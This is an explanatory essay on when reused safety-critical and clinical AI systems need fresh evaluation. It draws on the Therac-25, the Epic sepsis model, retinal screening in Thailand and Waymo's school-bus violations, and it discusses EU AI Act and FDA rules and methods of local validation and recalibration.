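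After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, investigated why his Therac-20 had long been blowing fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same software error as in Tyler. On the Therac-20, protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. The older machine's good safety record had depended on those circuits, and AECL could not count on the same record after removing them.

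A fresh evaluation would have listed what each interlock prevented and checked whether the new machine still prevented it. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault. The Tyler clinic treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and its physicist had to practise typing quickly before he could trigger the fault at will. An independent circuit would have protected patients even if nobody had found the fault.

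Reuse explains only part of what went wrong. Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering and a design that relied on software for safety. One person had written the program over several years, with very little documentation, and fixing individual faults didn't make the machine safe. A machine built this way could easily have hurt people even if all its code had been new. But Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that software is safe because people have used it a lot elsewhere, since "[s]afety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

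### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records in many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

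*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or higher, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about 12% of which involved sepsis.

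Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But a higher cut-off would have lowered the sensitivity further, and the AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

The company's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, and the model flagged them. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. A team with time to spare might accept that workload, but a busy ward probably wouldn't.

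The move didn't cause all of the drop in AUC. As University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well on Epic's test partly by detecting that doctors had already started treatment. This resembles the surgical ink in the skin cancer example. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one, though he didn't consider its analysis wrong.

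A model's measured performance can depend a good deal on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. On the same patients, its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three established definitions. So some of the original model's drop would probably have appeared even at the hospitals where Epic developed it, if Epic had used the Michigan method there.

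But the original model's performance also varied between hospitals within a single study. Patel, Crusco and colleagues' *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports that the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

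A hospital could have discovered the low sensitivity quickly. Michigan had about eight hospitalisations with sepsis a day, so it could have collected 98 cases, the number in the earlier sample-size calculation, in less than two weeks. A sensitivity of 33% measured on 98 cases has a 95% interval of about 24% to 42%, which rules out 60%. The model could have run in the background during those two weeks. The hospital would also have needed staff who could do the analysis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes an editorial, published with the 2021 study, arguing that health systems must support data scientists for this purpose.

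Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune with their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it first.

| Health system | AUC | Cut-off giving 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
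|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The revised model ranked patients better than the original in all four systems, and its AUC was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the right cut-off varied widely between systems. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Emory or in Oregon, even though its AUC was the highest.

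The last column matters because Epic considers the scores unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before they had a reliable score. At Michigan, 70% of cases remained and the model's sensitivity among them was 60%, so it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases. A hospital with a slower laboratory would get less benefit from the same model.

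Because every system had tuned the model, the study can't separate the effects of tuning and the new design. It also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, according to Epic.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and roughly 200 retinal specialists. Google had trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs, and worked with the country's health ministry to try it in the national screening programme.

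The model first did well on stored photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the Thai programme. Its rate of missed cases was 23 percentage points lower than the graders', and its false positive rate was about two points higher. Because the patients were Thai, the test answered one of the most obvious objections to moving the model. But it included only photographs clear enough for a diagnosis.

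For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, where the nurses took the photographs that the model assessed. Lighting varied between the clinics, and some photographs were blurred or had dark areas. The model conservatively rejected some photographs that a clinician might have been able to read.

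Under the study's original rules, anyone with an ungradable photograph was automatically referred to an ophthalmologist. This precaution can cause many needless journeys. Suppose the invented community programme used the same rule, and 200 of every 1,000 people had an ungradable photograph. The model would refer about 93 of the other 800, and the rule would refer all 200, so referrals would rise from 116 to 293. Measuring the model's sensitivity and specificity on gradable photographs would not reveal these extra referrals.

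The researchers changed the rule after seeing how it worked, and didn't have to retrain the model to do so. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records to make sure a referral was necessary. This avoided some unnecessary travel, missed work and worry.

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then reported the model's results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who also read the images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The 95% interval for the model's sensitivity was 87.1% to 95.0%, so the model would have met the 85% threshold from the retinal example.

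This is good evidence that the model could detect disease in ordinary Thai clinics, but weaker evidence that the programme could run without specialists, because specialists read every image as a safeguard. The study also excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed. Almost a third of patients (31.5%) were referred for disease, poor vision or ungradable images, which is a lot for a country with so few specialists. The fieldwork took place alongside this study, so there is no clean comparison of results before and after the researchers changed the referral rule.

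Thailand is still the best example among these cases of how to move a system. The researchers tested the model on local photographs, watched people use it, changed the procedure and measured performance with patients while specialists provided a second check. The clinic visits were particularly valuable because they revealed a problem in the referral rule that no collection of photographs could have shown.

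### Predicting who will respond to a drug

Local data can mislead even when the new setting looks almost identical to the old one. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, published in Science in 2024, Adam Chekroud and colleagues used data from five clinical trials, with about 1,500 patients in total, to build models to predict which people with schizophrenia would improve on antipsychotic drugs.

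Moving a model between these trials changed its setting less than most moves do. The patients had the same diagnosis and took the same class of drug, and the trials had collected similar information under controlled conditions. The models predicted outcomes well in the trial used to build them, but no better than chance in the other trials. Building models on several trials combined didn't improve predictions for the trial left out.

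Evaluating the models on a second trial was enough to show that they were useless outside the first. Many developers of medical models never run such an evaluation, because data on treatment outcomes are expensive and scarce.

It's less clear why the models failed. The trials may have differed in ways that mattered, such as how ill the patients were. The five trials also averaged only about 300 patients each, so the models may have learned chance patterns that had little to do with the drugs. Either way, a doctor who relied on the models to choose a treatment would be misled. But predicting how someone will respond to a psychiatric drug is much harder than finding a haemorrhage in a photograph, so these results shouldn't be taken as typical of medical AI.

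### Driverless taxis in new cities

Waymo developed its driverless taxi service mainly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In 2025 it began carrying passengers in Austin and Atlanta, after testing its cars there. The roads, weather and local drivers were different, but some important rules were the same. For example, every American state requires drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off, with some exceptions for divided roads.

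In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Some happened after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles by updating it remotely. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. None of the reported violations in Austin had injured anyone.

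The move to Austin may have revealed this fault rather than caused it. Austin's school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, so the school district could count the violations. Waymo's cars may have made the same mistake unrecorded in Phoenix or Los Angeles, but outsiders can't tell without similar counts from those cities.

They also can't calculate how often the cars failed from the 19 violations without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. If the cars met 1,000, they failed about 2% of the time, and 150 staged encounters would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If they met 10,000, the same chance would have required about 1,500 staged encounters. Waymo could have staged 150 with a borrowed bus in a few days, but would probably have needed simulation for 1,500. Asking the school district for its camera footage from the first week of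 term would have been easier than either.

Waymo's crash record held up much better. Its lack of serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, mentioned earlier, is evidence that the move succeeded. But crash figures can't show whether cars stop for school buses, since a car can illegally pass many of them without hitting a child. A company that enters a new city therefore needs separate thresholds for crashes and for dangerous traffic violations.

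### How often performance holds

Boards of inquiry investigate reused systems only when they fail, so well-known cases exaggerate how often reuse fails. Collecting every published test of a group of systems, whatever the result, gives a better estimate. Patel and colleagues did this for the predictive models that Epic offers hospitals. They found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

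| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care (one study) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

AUC fell by 0.03 or less for three of the six models and by more than 0.10 for the other three. A hospital couldn't have predicted from Epic's figures alone which models would have the larger drops. The intensive care and end-of-life models had almost the same AUC in Epic's tests, but one dropped by 0.01 and the other by 0.13.

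Some of the losses seem to come from differences in patients more than in hospitals. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model included only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered adults aged 65 or older in general and found an AUC of 0.82. The model seems to have lost some accuracy among older adults and considerably more among people with cancer, although the studies also took place in different hospitals.

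The review is less selective than a list of disasters, but it still depends on what researchers chose to study and publish. A hospital that finds nothing wrong has less reason to write a paper. But hospitals with the staff to test a model may be better at installing it, so results elsewhere could be worse.

An average can also hide large differences between places. The deterioration model's average AUC across seven studies almost exactly matched Epic's figure, but individual results ranged from 0.63 in a group of 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 in surgical patients at one Yale New Haven hospital. Even among surgical patients within the Yale system, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals.

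## When a new use needs fresh criteria, and what a fresh evaluation contains

No law would treat moving the deterioration model between the seven Yale hospitals as a new use, although its results varied among them. But nearly every rule covers a model that starts making decisions a doctor used to make. Most changes fall between these two cases, and lawmakers and engineers differ on which ones count as new uses.

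### What EU law counts as a new use

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use intended by its provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in that purpose. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all help to define it.

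A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, covers changes by someone other than the provider. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. So does a company that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system, but must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.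 It is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That exemption doesn't seem to apply to the retinal model, which would be high-risk from the start as a medical device.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. EU medical device law already gives a manufacturer's obligations to anyone who changes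 a device's intended purpose.

Providers have some control over the result of the test because it depends on their own documents. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. The community programme is within the intended purpose if the maker of the retinal model writes "for adults with diabetes", but outside it if the maker writes "for patients of specialist eye clinics". A broad description is reasonable if the provider has tested the model in a broad range of places, but otherwise it lets the provider avoid a reassessment that patients need.

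CERRE gives the example of a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. An employer that also uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, and adds new data and video analysis, has probably modified it substantially. It is less clear whether an employer has done so if it extends the tool to every job it advertises, or lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Changing a cut-off can alter the tool's errors as much as retraining does, so exempting that change just because the code is the same would be a mistake.

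In June 2026, official guidance on these cases was still pending. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, which would suit Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, three of the members that gave its project support or input. But it also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would close the most obvious loophole.

Another gap is that the definition requires "a change to an AI system". If the community programme installs the retinal model without altering it, arguably only the patients have changed. Article 25 covers a change of purpose without a change to the system, but only if the system was not already high-risk. On this reading, the programme would not become the provider, though it would probably breach a separate duty to follow the instructions for use.

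### The FDA's test

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA application for a major change in a device's intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In retinal screening, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Nothing comparable was on the market, so it went through a pathway for new types of device. A smaller change can also need the agency's approval. In 2023 Eyenuk obtained a further clearance so that clinics could use its EyeArt screening system with another make of camera. A manufacturer can now agree on some changes of this kind with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

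The FDA regulates manufacturers, not the practice of medicine, so an American doctor can generally use an authorised device on patients outside its stated indications without asking the agency. If the community programme moved the model on its own initiative, the FDA's test might never apply.

Hospitals that build their own models are a harder case. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, separate from the one for commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

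### How car engineers reuse parts

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, contains two approaches to reuse. It doesn't apply to medical software, but its reasoning does.

Under the "proven in use" approach, a manufacturer relies on a part's record in existing vehicles instead of some of the usual development evidence. At the highest safety level, the record must support a rate below one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours, with 70% confidence. If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of no incidents in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting that chance to 30% gives

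e^(−λt) = 0.3, so t ≈ 1.2/λ

That is 1.2 billion hours without an incident, or a million cars each driven 400 hours a year for three years. The record counts only if the part and its conditions of use are the same, or very nearly the same, as before. The Therac-25's software would have failed this test no matter how many hours it had run on older machines, because those machines had circuits that the Therac-25 lacked.

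A "safety element out of context" is a part that a supplier develops without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker checks each assumption before installing the part. If an assumption is false, engineers work out the consequences and change either the part or the car.

This approach works only for assumptions someone has written down. Ariane 5's engineers had no stated speed limit to compare with the new flight path. The problem is worse for a trained model, because its developers may not know what it relies on. They would not list "the photographer gives pupil-widening drops to worrying patients" as an assumption unless they had already discovered the shortcut.

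### One model and three changes

Suppose the retinal model's instructions specify a table-mounted camera, patients of specialist clinics, and a doctor who reviews every result. The community programme wants to change all three. The table covers each change separately, and its FDA row applies if the manufacturer makes the change.

| Test | New camera | New population | No doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
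| EU AI Act | Substantial if unplanned and it affects accuracy or the stated purpose | Probably a new purpose, but unclear if the software stays the same | Almost certainly substantial, because the Act requires human oversight |
| FDA | Usually a new application, unless an authorised plan covers the camera | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New application |
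| Proven in use | The old record counts only if the images are nearly equivalent | The old record doesn't count | The old record doesn't count |
| Out of context | Check the assumptions about image quality | Check prevalence, stage of disease and other illnesses | Check how many errors the doctor was catching |

Removing the doctor has the clearest legal consequences, even though the software and its measured sensitivity stay the same. Those consequences seem justified. If the doctor catches 80% of the model's misses, removing the doctor raises the share of people with the disease who go undiagnosed from 2% to 10%.

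The new population is harder to classify legally, but its lower prevalence alone makes most referrals wrong. A developer who re-evaluates only when the law clearly requires it could therefore miss one of the most important changes.

The out-of-context approach suggests a better working rule, which is to treat a use as new if it contradicts any assumption behind the old evidence or thresholds. Microsoft's clauses on new uses leave that decision to the product team. The team can decide more reliably by checking a written list of assumptions than by relying on a general impression that two clinics are similar.

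### Listing what has changed

A fresh evaluation starts with that list of assumptions. The developers know some of them and the community programme knows others, so they need to write the list together. Article 25's requirement to disclose known limitations and failure modes should help when a different organisation takes over the model.

| Assumption behind the old evidence | True in the community? | What to do |
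|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients have the disease | No, 2% do | Correct the scores and reset the cut-off |
| A trained photographer uses a table-mounted camera | No, a nurse uses a portable one | Test sensitivity again and count unusable photographs |
| Referred patients see a specialist the same day | No, they wait weeks and travel | Reset the cost of a false alarm |
| A doctor reviews every result | No | Replace this safeguard or require better performance |
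| Graders count mild disease as disease | Not known | Ask the programme, then regrade the old photographs if necessary |
| The model file and its software are the same | Yes | Keep the old software tests |

An assumption marked "not known" should count as failed until someone finds out whether it holds. One phone call might settle the question about mild disease.

### Resetting the thresholds

The programme next decides how bad each error is in its own setting and recalculates the cut-off, as in the earlier examples.

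The new criteria also depend on how many patients the hospital can examine. Suppose it can examine 80 referred patients for every 1,000 people screened, and the programme aims to find at least 17 of the 20 who have the disease. That leaves room for at most 63 false alarms among the 980 healthy people, so the new criteria are a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 93.6%. The clinic's pass mark of 85% specificity would allow 147 false alarms.

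At its present cut-off, the model would raise 98 false alarms, too many to pass. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but might miss too many cases, and the programme needs local data to find out whether it would. The programme should write down its criteria for both false alarms and missed cases before looking at that data.

### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients while staff work as if it weren't there. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing a model first on a site's stored records, if there are any, and then in a silent trial, comparing its output with what clinicians eventually find.

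The community programme screens 500 people a day, so it could screen 4,900 people in about ten days, enough to include the 98 diseased patients from the earlier sample-size calculation. The main expense would be establishing who has the disease, because giving everyone a £100 specialist examination would cost £490,000.

The programme could instead examine all 568 or so people whom the model flags and a random fifth of the rest, which would cost about £143,000. But a one-in-five sample of the people the model doesn't flag would contain only about two of its ten or so misses. By chance it might contain none or four, so the estimated sensitivity could be anywhere from 81% to 100%. It would be better to sample more heavily from people whose scores are just below the cut-off, where many of the misses are likely to be, and correct for the uneven sampling in the calculation.

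The programme also needs to decide beforehand what to do when the silent model flags a possible case that staff missed. Leaving the patient untreated to preserve the experiment would be indefensible. A specialist outside the screening team can review such cases promptly without showing the scores to the screeners.

### Recalibrating or retraining

If the model ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, the programme can recalibrate it. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to local results:

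log odds of disease = a + b × (log odds according to the model)

Changing a moves every prediction up or down, and changing b makes predictions more or less extreme. The earlier correction for prevalence sets b to 1 and a to the logarithm of 4/49, or about −2.5. That correction turns a score of 90% into a risk of 42%. If the model's predictions are also too extreme in the community, so that b is 0.5, the same score means a risk of about 20%.

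Slopes that low occur in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the average slope, b, was 0.50, and only about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted.

Even a simple correction needs enough cases. If the programme finds 20 people with the disease among its first 1,000, the 95% interval for prevalence is about 1.1% to 2.9%. If a missed case is still 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off on the original score could be anywhere from 31% to 54% across that interval. In *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19*, a study of COVID-19 models in American veterans, the small number of cases limited how precisely the researchers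 could re-estimate prevalence, which may have made the models' calibration worse.

Recalibration doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so it can't help if the model no longer recognises disease in photographs from the portable camera. In that case the developers need to retrain the model, and Youssef and colleagues suggest using data from the silent trial. They note that even a small amount can be valuable.

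However, developers need to test a retrained model on patients they didn't use to retrain it. If the programme retrains the model on 49 of its 98 cases and measures a sensitivity of 90% on the other 49, the lower bound is only 83%. The programme would have to collect about twice as many cases to show that the retrained model meets the 85% threshold. Fitting only a and b carries much less risk of overfitting, because two numbers can't store the details of many patients.

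### Rechecking safeguards and releasing the model

Suppose the silent trial shows that no cut-off meets both of the programme's criteria. A remote grader could check the 116 photographs per 1,000 that the model flags. If the grader dismisses half of the 98 false alarms and keeps 95% of the 18 true cases, about 66 people go to the hospital, and 17 of them have the disease. The model and grader together then meet both criteria, and at £5 a photograph the grading costs £580 per 1,000 people. The programme has to measure the grader's performance in the trial too, because the result depends on the grader as much as on the model.

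The programme must also reset the clinic's alarm limits and recheck every other safeguard. For example, a fallback that relies on a specialist in the next room won't work in a village hall.

Other systems may also depend on the model's output. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and the ward's warning system uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. If the first vendor recalibrates its model, perhaps making it more accurate for elderly patients, the ratings change meaning, and the ward system may start to miss patients who are getting worse. This could happen even if the update was within an approved plan and nobody had changed the ward system, so someone at the hospital has to test the two together.

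The programme can then release the model in stages. The first stage should measure how people respond to the results, which a silent trial can't show. If only 60% of referred patients make the journey, a model that finds 18 cases per 1,000 people leads to treatment for about 11 of them. Arranging transport might then do more good than improving the model.

### Which old evidence still counts

Repeating the whole evaluation would waste money. CERRE explains that the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, doesn't require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. The list of assumptions shows which tests those are. For example, the programme can keep a test that the software reads image files correctly if the software and file format are the same, but not a test that the camera rejects blurred photographs, because it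 is using another camera.

The measured sensitivity of 90% is still useful for deciding whether the model is worth a local trial, but it no longer shows that the model meets the threshold.

Old failures usually deserve more weight than old successes. If the model did badly with cataract patients in the clinic, the programme should expect the same in the community until somebody shows otherwise. But it shouldn't assume that good results with clear photographs will carry over to photographs from another camera.

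### Whether every site needs its own test

Researchers disagree about how much of this work each site should have to do. Youssef and colleagues want a local test before every deployment, repeated regularly afterwards. Developers usually rely on external validation, which means testing a model on data from outside the place where they built it. Youssef and colleagues argue that developers often choose these datasets for their availability, and that a good result on one or two of them doesn't show how the model will perform elsewhere. It also can't show whether a model is useful, since that depends on what local staff do with its output.

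Their argument is strongest for models whose inputs reflect how a hospital works, such as when doctors order tests. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. The argument is weaker for a model whose only input is a photograph, although cameras and photographers also differ between hospitals.

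Van Calster and colleagues agree that a site should test a model before using it, but they also want more external validation. They argue that no model is ever fully validated, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. Good results from dozens of places would not guarantee success at the next one, but they would show how much performance varies between places, which a single local test can't.

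That variation is the best guide to whether a local test is worth doing. For the COVID-19 model, Van Calster and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.77, but a new site could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87, so a hospital would be unwise to use the model without testing it. If the range were 0.76 to 0.78, the hospital would learn almost nothing new from testing how well the model ranks its patients. It might still need to check calibration, which they find usually varies more than ranking does between places and over time. For example, the calibration of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths from heart surgery, drifted in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, yet its AUC showed no steady decline.

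An AI system is "never validated" in the sense that nobody can rule out a bad result at the next site. But that doesn't mean every site should do a full study, any more than every hospital should repeat a drug trial before prescribing the drug.

A small site may need years to collect enough cases. A clinic that screens 1,000 people a year and finds 20 with the disease would need nearly five years to collect 98 cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases, which would take five to ten years. The clinic could not run a test of this size every year, and waiting for the results could harm people who have no other access to screening.

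Hospitals also have more than one system to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of American hospitals used AI in 2025. Those with at least one of the survey's 16 uses averaged more than nine.

### How many hospitals test locally

American hospitals report a good deal of testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey. The results below are for hospitals that used predictive AI.

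| Type of check | Done for all or most models | Done for at least some models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Monitoring after installation | 58% | 79% | 18% |

The share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 44%. In January 2025, Healthcare Dive reported similar figures of 61% and 44% from a study in Health Affairs. Other surveys found less testing. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy.

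These percentages probably overstate how many hospitals have done a test like the silent trial described above. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey counted evaluations that used data from the hospital "or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model on patients in a city. The percentages also don't show how many patients each hospital checked or whether it had set a pass mark. About one respondent in seven didn't know whether anyone had checked accuracy, even though the respondent was usually the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

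Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and members of hospital systems were more likely to test locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was also more common at hospitals that built their own models, probably because building and testing models require similar expertise. Small hospitals that buy models developed on other hospitals' patients may therefore be the least likely to test, although they arguably have the most reason to do so.

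### Cheaper ways to get the evidence

If 980 of a small clinic's first 1,000 patients are healthy, the clinic can measure specificity to within about two percentage points. It can find the share of unusable photographs in a week or two. The 20 patients with the disease are too few to show that sensitivity is above 85%, but enough to reveal a large drop. If the model catches only ten of them, its true sensitivity is very probably below 70%.

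The clinic could also invite people the hospital has already diagnosed. If the nurse photographs 98 of them with the portable camera, the clinic can test sensitivity without screening 4,900 people. Patients with a diagnosis tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so the clinic should include as many patients with early signs as possible. Even then, the measured sensitivity may be somewhat too high.

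**Pooled testing** is another option. Ten small clinics with the same camera and procedure would see about 200 cases a year between them, enough to reach 98 in six months. But an average can hide a site where the model performs badly. If the model catches 94% of cases in nine clinics and 50% in the tenth, the pooled figure is about 90%, and its lower bound is above 85%. Someone would have to look at the tenth clinic's results separately, about ten of 20, to see the problem. For pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia* pooled individual patients' records and examined performance both on average and within each group. It could test only 24 of 131 published models, partly because the records lacked some of the information the other models needed. Clinics that plan to pool their results should agree in advance on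 what to record.

**Shared assurance laboratories** would test models for many hospitals, using data and specialists that a small clinic can't afford. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina, two of Youssef's co-authors, were among those who proposed a national network of such laboratories in the medical journal JAMA. A laboratory could test the retinal model on photographs from 20 types of camera and publish the results for each. The clinic would still have to check whether its nurse takes sharp photographs and whether patients turn up at the hospital, because the laboratory couldn't test either.

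**Borrowing strength** means combining a few local cases with the earlier results, usually giving the earlier ones less weight. Suppose the model caught 200 of 223 diseased patients in the specialist clinic and 18 of 20 in the small clinic. If each earlier patient counts as much as a local one, the lower bound on sensitivity is about 86% and the model passes, but at a tenth of that weight the bound drops to about 80% and it fails. To pass, the model needs each earlier patient to count at least about 0.6 times as much as a local one.

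Choosing that weight requires judging how similar the two settings are, which the local test was meant to measure. Some methods automatically reduce the weight when the two sets of results differ, but 20 cases are rarely enough to show a clear difference. A model with a true sensitivity of 75% in the small clinic would still catch at least 18 of 20 cases about 9% of the time. Borrowing works best with separate evidence that the settings are similar, such as good results from other clinics with the same portable camera.

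**Scaling the criteria to the risk** would save the most work. A hospital that uses AI to predict missed appointments learns within days whether each prediction was right, at almost no cost, and a wrong prediction usually does little harm. It can start with a short trial and monitor the results. A model that decides alone whether someone needs an eye specialist should need much stronger evidence. Hospitals have to judge the risk by what happens to patients, regardless of which department uses the tool. Fierce Healthcare quotes researchers who suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative uses as less risky. Yet a scheduling tool that double-books patients predicted to miss appointments can leave the poorest of them waiting longest.

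The small clinic's best plan is probably to use pooled results from similar clinics for sensitivity, and to measure specificity, the rate of unusable photographs and attendance locally. In the first year, it could also have a grader check everyone the model doesn't refer. That costs a small fraction of a full local study and protects patients while the evidence accumulates, provided the grader rarely refers healthy people.

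## General-purpose models, which have no single intended use

The small clinic can plan its tests because it knows what the retinal model is for, but nobody can plan that way for a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. In one afternoon, the same model might explain a referral letter to a patient, check the clinic's accounts and help the receptionist's son with an essay. Its developer can't list such uses in advance, let alone decide how many errors would be acceptable in each. The model's high score on a medical exam is weak evidence that the patient will understand the letter after reading its explanation.

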